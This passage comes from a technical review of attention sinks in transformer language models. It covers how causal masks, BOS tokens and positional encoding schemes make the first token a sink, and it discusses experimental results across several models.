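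The first token's vector at every layer is a fixed function of its own embedding, whether or not the model uses absolute position embeddings. If it does, the starting vector is $e_1+p_1$. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) makes the same point by treating attention as a graph in which every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, ran eight prompts that all began with the BOS token through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The first position's vector was identical across prompts at every layer they measured, as it must be in any model with a correct causal mask. The vector's length is more informative, growing in the Llama model from 1.13 at the embedding to about 594 in the middle layers.

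In a model without a BOS token, the first position's vector depends on the first word. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and looked at heads that attend to that token from a later position. In two of these heads, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the direction in which the head's output varied most. Massive activations therefore don't completely erase the token's identity, although these percentages don't measure how much variation between tokens remains.

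A fixed function of the embedding isn't yet a mark, because the model has to recognise an unmixed output without knowing which token produced it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, suggest that it can use the output's length. In their simplified model, every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ to a common axis, and the vectors are otherwise random. Leaving out $W_O$, the expected squared length of the output is

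$$\mathbb{E}\,\|o_i\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^2$$

The sum of squared weights is 1 at the first position and smaller wherever a head splits its attention between tokens. With $\alpha=0.5$, the length is 1 at the first position, about 0.79 for an even average of two tokens and 0.51 for an even average of 64. Measurements without a BOS token show the same trend. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output of the first attention layer has an average length of 0.87 at position 1, 0.66 at position 9 and 0.59 at position 65.

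However, length alone would be a poor signal, since in Llama-3.2-1B it averages 1.04 at position 1 and 1.03 at position 2. The direction of the output must carry much of the information. Peng and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, after two layers, the first position's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text, even without a BOS token.

They also trained models with a fixed mask that marks the first token, so the models don't have to identify it. The mask reserves some coordinates of the residual stream for the first position and the rest for all other positions. These models formed the sink earlier in training than ordinary transformers and outperformed them.

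### The circuit that marks the first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how Llama 2 7B marks the first token. In the first layer's attention heads, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so the token attends more to other tokens than to itself. The first token can attend only to itself because no tokens precede it.

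The first two positions are much easier to tell apart this way than by their lengths. Suppose a token's logit on itself is 0 and its logit on any other token is 3. The second token then gives itself only about 5% of its attention, while the first gives itself 100%. After the first attention layer, Yona and colleagues could separate first tokens from all others with a flat boundary, and one neuron in the first layer's MLP separated them perfectly. For many tokens, a single attention head was enough to write the mark, but which head depended on the token.

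The second layer's MLP then amplifies the mark. Two of its neurons write the large values, and setting those neurons to zero greatly reduced the length of the first token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues identified the same MLP as the source of massive activations in Llama 2 7B. Yona and colleagues also found one or two such neurons in the second or third layer of LLaMA-1-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, so the amplifying step seems common, but they saw this behaviour of the first attention layer only in Llama 2.

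A circuit that detects unmixed values should make mistakes when a text repeats one token many times. An average of identical values equals any one of them, so a long run of the same token eventually looks like a text that has just begun. Yona and colleagues proved that as a run following a fixed prefix grows, the representation of its last token approaches that of the same token alone. The proof covers any bounded positional scheme that acts only on queries and keys, such as rotary encoding.

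The prefix can delay this for a long time. Suppose it has five tokens, each with a logit 3 higher than the repeated token's. Their exponentials are about 20 times as large, so after $n$ repetitions the prefix still receives a share of

$$\frac{5e^3}{5e^3+n}$$

which is 50% after 100 repetitions and 9% after 1,000. The models did need many repetitions before the repeated token became a sink, from about 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Llama 2, some words never became sinks, including "Another" and "dust", so the value average can't be the whole explanation.

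### Making a later token look first

In September 2026 Kiya and colleagues tested the mask's role directly by forcing a later token to attend only to itself, as the mask forces the first token to do. They did this to the token at position 16 in 100 WikiText passages, each 64 tokens long with no BOS token. The table gives the sink rate at that position.

| Model | Unchanged | Forced in all layers | Forced only in layers 1 to 3 |
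|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 47.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% |

The forced entry adds only about 0.02 to the average attention that position 16 receives, so nearly all of the increase comes from later tokens. Massive activations also appeared at position 16. Restricting the intervention to layers 1 to 3 kept at least 90% of the effect. Forcing self-attention only in the middle or late layers had no effect, as we would expect if early MLPs turn the mark into a massive activation. The result also held at positions 8 and 32.

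With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the intervention lowered the sink rate at position 1 of Llama-3.2-3B from 81% to 42%, but the rate at the new sink, position 16, was only 1%. Many heads evidently split their surplus attention between the two tokens.

Peng and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Li and colleagues (a different paper from Li's clamping tests). Blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier positions was enough to make it a sink, and so was increasing the variance of its attention output. Simply lengthening its vector was not enough.

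Forcing a token to attend to itself also leaves its values unmixed, so these interventions can't show which of the two matters. Kiya and colleagues separated them using 64-token texts in which all but one of the tokens were the same. In "home home cat home home", for example, the second "home" can attend to the first, but its output still contains only one kind of value, and mixing begins at "cat". The table shows the sink rate at position 1, averaged over 100 random pairs of tokens.

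| Model | All tokens the same | Different token first | Different token second | Different token third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 77.5% | 79.6% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 77.4% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 41.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0% | 15.5% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When all tokens are the same, every position in Llama-3.2-3B has massive activations and none stands out, so attention spreads over the whole text. A single different token restores the sink. If it comes third, the two identical tokens before it both become sinks, even though the second can attend to the first. An unmixed attention output is therefore enough to make a token a sink in this model, even if the token doesn't attend only to itself.

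It is unclear why a different token hardly helped in Pythia-1B when forced self-attention worked well. Text length may be part of the reason. With the different token first, Pythia's sink rate was 62% at 16 tokens, 9% at 32 and below 1% at 64, while Mistral's fell from 67% to 15% over the same range. As the run of identical tokens grows, the different token makes up a smaller share of their average, so they approach the unmixed state again and compete with the first token for attention. Kiya and colleagues leave the cause open, but their attention maps for Pythia fit this explanation because the repeated tokens receive more attention than the different token and the one after it.

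### The BOS token as a separate cue

To separate the BOS token from the first position, Kiya and colleagues swapped it with the token at position 16.

| Model | Position 1, BOS in its usual place | Position 1 after the swap | Position 16 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 63.8% |

The BOS token attracts attention even in the middle of a text, so its embedding is a cue regardless of position. In the Llama models, the first position also remains a strong sink when the BOS token is swapped with an ordinary word later in the text. After this swap, at least two thirds of the heads in Llama-2-7B give more than 30% of their average attention to each of the two positions. In Mistral, the sink mostly moves with the BOS token.

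The two cues also work at different depths. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.2-1B, and the first-token sink rate fell from 90.3% to 79.5%. From the third layer onwards, however, the rates were 91.5% and 90.9%, so nearly all of the loss was in the first two layers. We can recover the rates for those layers from the published averages:

| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 onwards |
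|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS token | 64% | nearly 100% | 91.5% |
| Without BOS token | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Heads can detect the BOS embedding immediately, but they can use the mark from the causal mask only after the early MLPs have amplified it, which takes two layers in this model. A sink on the BOS token may not need that amplification. When Kiya and colleagues moved the token in Mistral, the sink appeared in an earlier layer than the massive activation did.

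Removing the BOS token from Mistral cut its sink rate from 87.5% to 1.9% in Peng and colleagues' test. They attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each position attends to only a fixed number of recent tokens. They argue that because the BOS token soon drops out of this window, the model never learns to use the first position and relies on the BOS embedding instead.

### A disagreement about Llama-3.2-1B

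Ruscio and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Llama in June 2026. They describe the sink as anchored to a token, because it followed the BOS token to the ninth position and disappeared when they replaced the BOS token with a random uncommon token. This conflicts with the results of other researchers, who find strong sinks without a BOS token.

| Study | Model | Token at position 1 | Text length | Result at position 1 |
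|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruscio and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Random uncommon token, no BOS | 256 | Highest head average below 0.05 |
| Ruscio and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary token, BOS moved to position 9 | 256 | Highest head average 0.59 |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary token, no BOS | Up to 64 | 79.5% of heads above 0.3 |
| Kiya and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary token, no BOS | 64 | 92.2% of heads above 0.3 |
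| Kiya and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Random token before 63 copies of another | 64 | 77.4% of heads above 0.3 |

The difference in metrics makes the conflict worse. Ruscio and colleagues take the highest average among the heads of a layer, so a single sink head is enough to produce a high value. A value below 0.05 means that no head in the layer gave the first token 5% of its attention on average, which is close to the 2.4% that uniform attention would give at 256 tokens. Longer texts lower the sink rate too little to plausibly explain so large a gap.

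Model size doesn't explain it either, because Peng and colleagues tested the same 1B model. The choice of token might, since the table has no other result for an uncommon first token in that model. But random first tokens became sinks in the 3B model, and Gu and colleagues found sink rates of about 90% on random text in two larger Llama models.

The most likely explanation is the choice of layer. Ruscio and colleagues define their measure separately for each layer, but they report one value per condition without naming the layer. A value from the first or second layer would agree with Peng and colleagues, who found no first-token sinks there without a BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues also report only 0.27 for Mistral with the BOS token in its usual place, although Kiya and colleagues found 98% of its heads above 0.3 in that condition. So at least some of the values seem to come from layers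 where sinks are weak. But they can't all come from the first two layers, because an ordinary first token scored 0.59.

The experiment is good evidence that the BOS token attracts a sink wherever it appears, but weak evidence that a Llama model needs the BOS token to form a sink at position 1. Measuring every layer of Llama-3.2-1B with both ordinary and uncommon first tokens would settle whether it does.

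### What the model saw first in training

Developers usually join training documents into one long stream and cut it into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin mid-sentence and its first token can be almost anything. They can instead put a BOS token at the start of every piece. Barbero and colleagues compared these formats in models with 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens in pieces of 2,048 tokens. In some runs a token could attend to everything before it in the piece, while in others it could attend only to earlier tokens in its own document.

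| Visible text | BOS token in training | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole piece | None | 65.1% | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Whole piece | Always first in the piece | 90.8% | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Own document | None | – | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Own document | At the start of each document | 83.3% | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Own document | Always first in the piece | 90.6% | 0.00% | 7.78 |

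In the first row, the test used the marker that separates documents in training as its BOS token. In the last row, every token could also attend to the BOS token at the start of the piece.

A model that always sees the BOS token first learns to depend on it completely, because training never requires a more general way to find the first position. Models whose training pieces often begin with ordinary text learn to use whatever token comes first. The model in the fourth row sees both cases, because a long document can run past the end of one piece, so that the next begins with ordinary text. This model forms a stronger sink with the BOS token but keeps a fairly strong one without it.

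Llama 2 fits this pattern. Most of its training pieces began with a more or less random token, and the model has a strong first-position sink with or without the BOS token. But the training format can't explain the disagreement about Llama-3.2-1B, because the conflicting results come from the same trained model.

It could explain Mistral's dependence on the BOS token at least as well as the sliding window does. A window isn't necessary for this dependence, since Barbero and colleagues' models could attend to whole pieces of text and still lost their sinks without a BOS token. A window also doesn't prevent a model from learning a first-position sink, since Gu and colleagues found such sinks in their own windowed models, which they tested without a BOS token.

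Still, Mistral differs from Barbero and colleagues' models in more than size. Removing the BOS token greatly raised those models' loss, but in Peng and colleagues' test it slightly lowered Mistral's, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral must have another way to limit its attention heads' output. Its massive activations on punctuation and common words may do this, but none of these experiments tested whether those tokens take over the BOS token's role.

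### Full stops, line breaks and other later sinks

Sinks also form on delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, even though these have plenty of earlier text to attend to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain these sinks with the same trigger direction. In several early heads, learned queries and keys make a delimiter attend mostly to itself, as the causal mask forces the first token to do. The delimiter's vector therefore ends up close to the direction that the MLP amplifies.

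A token's identity isn't enough to explain where massive activations appear, though. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that replace some or all of their softmax layers with linear attention, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size summary. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the massive activations were mainly on "Summer" and the first full stop. As in LLaMA2-7B, the second full stop wasn't a main site, even though it is the same token. The account of isolated delimiters would have to explain why only the first full stop is a main site.

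*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) counted which tokens became sinks later in a text. In Qwen3-14B, line breaks and spaces each made up about 20% of these secondary sinks, the digit 1 about 14%, and commas only 4%. In early layers, the researchers replaced a future sink's vector, or its attention or MLP output, with the average for tokens that don't become sinks. This often prevented the sink from forming in later layers, and it worked better the later the replacement was made, which suggests that several early layers contribute to these sinks. Kiya and colleagues say it is still an open question whether unmixed values can explain sinks that arise naturally in the middle of a text.

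The older model Transformer-XL has sinks on punctuation and other special tokens but not on the first token. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) attribute this to its training, which processes text in blocks and lets each block use stored states from the previous one. The first token of a later block can attend to earlier text, so the mask doesn't isolate it.

### Sinks that training moves

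Training can also attach the sink to a chosen position. Gu and colleagues did this with a fixed token in second or third place, and Fu and colleagues later tried more positions. With a fixed token at position 2, the sink moved there from the first token, but when the fixed token was at about position 16 or later, the sink stayed on the first token. This is likely because positions before the fixed token can't attend to it, whereas every position can attend to the first token.

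When Gu and colleagues randomised the first two tokens of every training sequence, the sink moved to the second token. When they randomised only the second, the sink stayed on the first, with a sink rate of 20.99%. The causal mask can't explain the move, because the second token can still attend to the first. The mask makes the first position easy to recognise, but training doesn't have to put the sink there.

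Gu and colleagues found sinks among all five tokens of a prefix that their model didn't have to predict, and the missing loss on those tokens may explain why. But tokens in such a prefix can normally attend to one another in both directions, so the first token is no longer limited to attending to itself. Because the experiment changes both conditions at once, it can't show which one spread the sink.

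Sliding windows provide a cleaner test. With a window of $w$ tokens, a query at position $i > w$ cannot attend to the first token, and the oldest token it can attend to is at position $i-w+1$. Gu and colleagues found that the sink does not move forward with the window, whereas it would if heads simply favoured the oldest visible token. In their experiments, and also in Mistral-7B, queries that could still attend to the first token of the text used it as a sink, while the oldest token in a later window typically received no special attention. The mask explains this difference, because the oldest token in a later window could attend to earlier tokens when the model computed its key, and its values were already mixed with information from them.

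## Sinks without positional encoding, and the schemes trained side by side

If the causal mask is enough to distinguish the first token, a model with no positional encoding (NoPE) should have sinks too. The mask is such a model's only source of information about order. It provides very little in the first layer, because a head's output at position $i$ stays the same however we rearrange the tokens before it. That output can depend on which tokens came earlier and how many there were, but only outputs in later layers can depend on their order.

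### Position from the first token

The number of earlier tokens is enough to recover a position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, give a construction that uses the first token as a reference point. Suppose that token carries a mark, such as the BOS embedding, and a head gives every token the same logit. At position $t$, each of the $t$ visible tokens gets a weight of $1/t$. If one coordinate of the value vector is 1 for the marked token and 0 for all others, the head's output in that coordinate is

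$$\frac1t\cdot 1 + \frac{t-1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac1t$$

This is 0.1 at $t=10$ and 0.01 at $t=100$, and an MLP can convert it into $t$. But the signal fades quickly, changing by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 and by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101.

A head that counts in this way is not a sink head. If the first token's logit is higher than the others by $a$, its weight becomes $e^a/(e^a+t-1)$. With $a=8$ the weight is 99.7% at position 10 and 96.8% at position 100, so the weight on a strong sink barely changes with position. The counting head also needs a sizeable value vector on the first token, while a no-op needs a small one. A NoPE model that uses the first token both to count and as a no-op would therefore need different heads for each.

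It isn't clear that trained models count like this. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of two models at a time, using the closest pair of heads in each layer. The NoPE model's patterns were most similar to those of a model with T5's relative bias, which depends on distance, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encoding. However, one close pair per layer is weak evidence about how a whole model works. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Puvvada and colleagues in which simple classifiers could read absolute positions from the residual streams of pure NoPE models, so those models at least contain the information.

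Dawes and colleagues also calculate how the mask's positional signal weakens at later positions when no token carries a mark. If the values are unrelated and a head attends evenly, its outputs at positions $a<b$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{a/b}$. This is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101, which the model can hardly tell apart, but only 0.71 for positions 1 and 2. A sink requires only that the model recognise the first token, which it can do even if it distinguishes most positions poorly.

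### How depth favours early tokens

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the attention matrices of successive layers to find the share of each position's final content that comes from each input token, directly or through other tokens. They prove that under a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the text.

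A three-token text with even attention in every layer shows why. The first token attends only to itself, so it receives nothing from the others, while each layer mixes more of its content into them. The first token's share of the last token's content is a third after one layer, 61% after two and 89% after four.

A penalty on distance works against this. Let $x$ be the distance between two tokens, $m$ the penalty per token and $n$ the number of layers after the first. Wu and colleagues show that the share is then proportional, within constant factors, to

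$$\binom{n+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes from one token to the other, and the exponential is the penalty. If we treat the expression as exact, it peaks at a distance of about $n/(e^m-1)$. With $m=0.223$, as in the paper's experiments, the most influential token is 4 positions back in a two-layer network and 20 positions back in a six-layer one. Adding layers therefore shifts influence toward earlier tokens, while a steeper penalty shifts it toward recent ones. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect in the paper's analysis.

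Wu and colleagues point out that their theorems for sliding windows and prefixes identify the same tokens that Gu and colleagues found to be sinks. But a token's influence can differ from the attention it receives. In the three-token example, no head gives the first token extra attention, yet its influence ends up dominating. With a sliding window, a distant query can't attend to the first token, but by the theorem that token still has nearly all the influence in a deep enough network. Conversely, a sink with a very short value vector receives a lot of attention but passes on little content.

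The theorems also leave out residual connections and MLPs. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of residual connections in small attention-only networks that had to find an item among eight and report its label. During training, the target item was equally likely to appear in any position. Each test sequence contained the item twice, with the correct label on only one copy. The table shows the networks' accuracy when the correctly labeled copy came first minus their accuracy when it came last, in percentage points.

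| Layers | NoPE, no residual | Distance penalty, no residual | NoPE, with residual | Distance penalty, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | −7.3 | 26.6 | −16.4 |
| 4 | 9.4 | −0.1 | – | – |
| 6 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| 10 | – | – | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Without residual connections, the networks behaved as the theory predicts, but with them, the NoPE network's preference for the first item shrank as layers were added. In a second version of the task, which used a fixed set of items, the preference grew with depth even with residual connections, from 5.3 points at two layers to 12.0 at ten. The theorem therefore seems to describe ordinary transformers better on some tasks than on others.

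In one of these experiments, the first layer of a two-layer NoPE network spread its attention almost evenly. The last of 17 tokens gave the first token 5.7% of its attention, close to the even share of 5.9%. In the second layer, later tokens gave the first token between 60% and 99% of their attention. We would expect this if mixing marks the first token, because uniform averaging in the first layer leaves only that token's vector unmixed. The network has no MLPs between its attention layers, so the sink can't depend on an MLP that writes massive activations.

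Wu and colleagues doubt that the mask lets a NoPE model imitate a positional encoding. They trained networks on data where the right item was always last. The NoPE network was still 20.4 points more accurate when that item came first, while a network with sinusoidal position embeddings learned to favour the last place by 55.8 points. But these networks lacked two things that Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction needs: a marked first token, and an MLP that turns $1/t$ into a position before the next attention layer. So the mask alone is a weak substitute for positional encoding in such networks, but the result doesn't rule out the construction in a full transformer.

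### Six schemes in the same small model

Gu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of positional schemes. They replaced the rotary encoding in the 60-million-parameter model from their training experiments with each of five alternatives, leaving the rest of the setup unchanged. They measured the sink rate on 100 texts of 64 tokens each, without a BOS token.

| Scheme | First-token sink rate | Validation loss |
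|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Absolute, sinusoidal | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Absolute, learned | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative bias (T5 style) | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | 20.78% | 3.71 |
| Rotary | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Sinks formed under every scheme, including no positional encoding (NoPE), so positional encoding is not necessary for a sink. The NoPE model had slightly more sinks than the rotary one.

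The ranking of the schemes is much less certain. Gu and colleagues report no repeated runs and tested one small model size with one threshold. The two absolute schemes have sink rates more than ten points above those of NoPE, ALiBi and rotary encoding, but doubling the rotary model's learning rate raised its rate by a similar amount, from 18.18% to 32.23%, so the gap could partly reflect how well a single learning rate suits each scheme. Texts of 64 tokens are also too short to show how schemes such as ALiBi behave as their penalty keeps growing with distance.

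The relative-bias model had the highest sink rate, but it trained so badly that the rate means little. T5 learns a separate bias for each range of distances. The formula in Gu and colleagues' paper instead adds the range's index, which increases with distance. If their code follows this formula, the bias pushed every query towards distant tokens. That would explain the poor loss and probably some of the attention to the first token, which is always the most distant one.

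### One token repeated throughout

A text that repeats a single token shows the differences between the schemes much more clearly. If there is no BOS token and the scheme adds nothing to the token embeddings, as with NoPE, ALiBi and rotary encoding, every position starts with the same vector. Each head then averages identical values, so its output is the same at every position, whatever its attention weights are. The MLP also receives the same input at every position, so the residual streams remain identical across positions at every layer.

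Within a head, every query and every key is now the same before any rotation, so only the positional scheme can make the logits differ. Under NoPE, all the logits equal some constant $c$, and the weights are even:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^c}{i\,e^c} = \frac1i$$

Under ALiBi, the constant cancels and the penalty remains:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{-m(i-j)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{i} e^{-m(i-r)}}$$

This weight is largest for the current token and smallest for the first. At position 10 with a slope of 1/2, the current token gets 40% of the attention and the first token gets 0.4%, while an even split would give each token 10%.

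Rotary encoding turns the query and key by different angles, so the logit varies with distance between $-\xi$ and $\xi$, where $\xi = \|q\|\,\|k\|/\sqrt{d_h}$. A token gets the most attention if its own logit is $\xi$ and all the others are $-\xi$, which gives the bound

$$A_{ij} \le \frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+i-1}$$

For a fixed $\xi$, the bound approaches zero as the text grows, so no token can remain a sink. In short texts, the bound may be too loose to rule out a sink. At position 64, it limits a token to 10.5% of the attention with $\xi=1$, but to 97.9% with $\xi=4$. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the result at 64 tokens, and the evidence at that length has to come from Gu and colleagues' measurements.

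| Model | Scheme | Sink rate, natural text | Sink rate, one repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Learned absolute | 77.00% | 62.28% |
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 92.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | Rotary | 97.49% | 0.00% |

GPT2-XL keeps most of its sink because it adds a different position vector to each copy of the repeated token, so the copies already differ at the input. When researchers swap the first position vector with another one, the sink moves with it. The other three models add no position vectors, so their sinks depend on differences between the tokens. Natural text always has these differences, which is why the rotary models have even more sinks than GPT2-XL there.

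Fu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on several models and compared their attention maps. GPT-2 kept its sink, Llama 2 lost it, and so did BLOOM, a model with ALiBi. One result looks like an exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses rotary encoding, but its first-token sink survived. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned extra logit in its softmax, and the formula shows how this could work. Let $b$ be the extra logit and $c$ the logit of each repeated token, and ignore the rotation. The head's output at position $i$, before $W_O$, is

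$$\frac{i\,e^{c}}{e^{b}+i\,e^{c}}\;v$$

With $b=c$, this is half of $v$ at position 1, 91% at position 10 and 99% at position 100. The outputs now differ by position, so the argument that all residual streams stay identical fails in the first layer. The share of attention on the extra logit shrinks roughly as $1/i$, much like the weight on the marked token in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction. A logit that belongs to no token can thus supply the positional information that the rotary scheme doesn't put into the residual stream.

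### Larger NoPE models

Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, measured sinks in much larger NoPE models and longer texts. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 750 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on texts of up to 65,536 tokens. To test the models, they hid a sentence halfway through a long document and asked the model to retrieve it. The table shows the attention from the question and answer to the document's first ten tokens, averaged over all heads and layers.

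| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 38.6% | 35.4% | 34.6% |
| NoPE | 30.6% | 28.1% | 8.5% |
| Rotary with QK-Norm | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If attention were spread evenly over 32,000 tokens, ten tokens would get only 0.03% of it, so the NoPE model has a strong sink at this length. At 128,000 tokens, about twice the longest text in its training, most of the sink disappears. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a related change, in which heads spread their attention over more tokens at lengths where a NoPE model fails.

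Dilution could explain the drop. If the sink's logit stays the same distance above the others while the number of other tokens quadruples, its share of attention falls from 28.1% to 8.9%, close to the measured 8.5%. But the same calculation gives only 9.9% at 32,000 tokens, where the measured share was 28.1%. Training may therefore make the heads strengthen the sink as the text grows, but only up to the lengths used in training. The figures are averages over many heads, so the match between 8.9% and 8.5% could be a coincidence. The rotary model doesn't show the same drop, and the experiment doesn't show why.

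QK-Norm had a larger effect than removing the positional encoding. It normalises queries and keys, which limits the size of the logits. Each head in these models has 128 dimensions, so if the learned gains stay near 1, a logit can't exceed about $\sqrt{128}\approx 11.3$. For one token to receive half of the attention among 8,000 others, its logit must be about 9 higher than theirs, which requires a cosine difference of about 0.8. However, QK-Norm doesn't always prevent sinks, since the Qwen3 models also use it and have strong sinks on short texts.

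### Hybrid models

Few developers remove positional encoding from a whole model. In Yang and colleagues' test, the pure NoPE model had a loss of 1.58, compared with 1.52 for the rotary model, and scored lower on standard benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka lists SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B among recent models that use NoPE in some layers and rotary encoding in others.

Yang and colleagues also trained such a hybrid, in which the two kinds of layer alternate. They fine-tuned it with several values of the rotary base, a constant in the formula for the rotation angles. The standard base is 10,000, and a larger one slows the rotation. They then measured attention at 32,000 tokens separately for each kind of layer.

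| Rotary base | First ten tokens, NoPE layers | First ten tokens, rotary layers | Question and answer, NoPE layers | Question and answer, rotary layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 31.4% |
| 100,000 | 32.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| 2 million | 32.5% | 11.1% | 3.0% | 26.1% |
| 4 million | 34.9% | 9.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |

The NoPE layers have the sink and do the long-distance retrieval, while the rotary layers attend to nearby text. With a rotary base of 10,000, the NoPE layers gave the hidden sentence 7.7% of their attention, compared with 0.04% for the rotary layers. A head that searches a whole document will often find nothing relevant, so a no-op is clearly useful to it.

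The result doesn't show that rotary encoding prevents sinks, because the pure rotary model gave the first ten tokens 35.4% of its attention at this length, with a base of 2 million. At the same base, the hybrid's rotary layers gave them 11.1%, so combining rotary layers with NoPE layers seems to reduce the sink in the rotary layers by about two thirds. The fall from 11.1% to 0.5% comes from the smaller base. Yang and colleagues measured only queries at the end of long documents, so the rotary layers could still use the first token as a sink in short texts or near the beginning of long ones.

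Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, report a result that appears to be the opposite but is compatible with this one. They trained hybrids, mostly with up to about a billion parameters, including some that combine rotary and NoPE heads within a layer. They distinguish "retrieval heads", which need distant tokens, from "streaming heads", which mostly need only the sink and recent tokens. The rotary heads were streaming heads more often than the NoPE heads were. But this classification depends on whether a head can do without distant tokens, not on how much attention the sink receives, so a rotary head that attends almost entirely to nearby text would also count as a streaming head. Both studies found that NoPE attention reaches further back.

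Sinks are also common in Jamba, where only 4 of the 32 layers use softmax attention. Those 4 layers have no explicit positional encoding. The other 28 are Mamba layers, which process the text in order and keep a running summary of it. Gu and colleagues measured first-token sink rates of 88.48% in Jamba-v0.1 and 87.88% in Jamba-1.5 Mini. The main exceptions were several heads in the third attention layer.

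In hybrids, NoPE layers can also get information about the distance between tokens from the other layers. Dawes and colleagues show this for sliding-window attention. If a head averages the last $w$ tokens evenly, the similarity of its outputs at two positions $d$ tokens apart is about $1-d/w$ inside the window and zero beyond it. With a window of 64, the similarity is 0.84 for tokens ten positions apart, anywhere in the text. In a pure NoPE model, it is 0.995 at position 1,000 and gets closer to 1 later in the text. In hybrids of up to 350 million parameters, the NoPE heads learned to use this signal, and their logits favoured recent tokens.

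Yang and colleagues found strong sinks in the NoPE layers of their hybrid, although a preference for recent tokens should weaken a distant sink. The two can coexist if the first token's key has a large enough lead over the others. Dawes and colleagues didn't measure sinks, so nobody has compared the two effects in one model. Kimi K3 would allow a test at a much larger scale, since its full-attention layers use NoPE. But those layers also have output gates, so if Rizwan and colleagues find little attention on the first token in their planned measurements, the gates could be the reason.

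## The sink in models with absolute position embeddings

In a model with absolute position embeddings, the first token's residual stream contains the vector $p_1$ before the first layer runs, which marks the token as first. A NoPE or rotary model has to derive this information from the causal mask or a BOS token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces $p_1$ through the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to the attention logits that produce the sink.

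### The part of the logit that ignores the query

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector to every query and another to every key, which the Llama models do not. If $x_i$ is the normalised residual stream at position $i$, then

$$q_i = x_iW_Q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_jW_K + b_K$$

The vector $b_K$ is different from the key bias of earlier sections, which is an extra key of its own. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

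$$q_i\cdot k_j = (x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K) + (x_iW_Q)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms don't contain $j$. They shift all of a query's logits by the same amount, and the softmax cancels them. The first term compares the contents of the two tokens. The third term,

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(x_jW_K)$$

depends on the token that receives the attention but not on the query, so it raises or lowers that token's logit equally for every later position.

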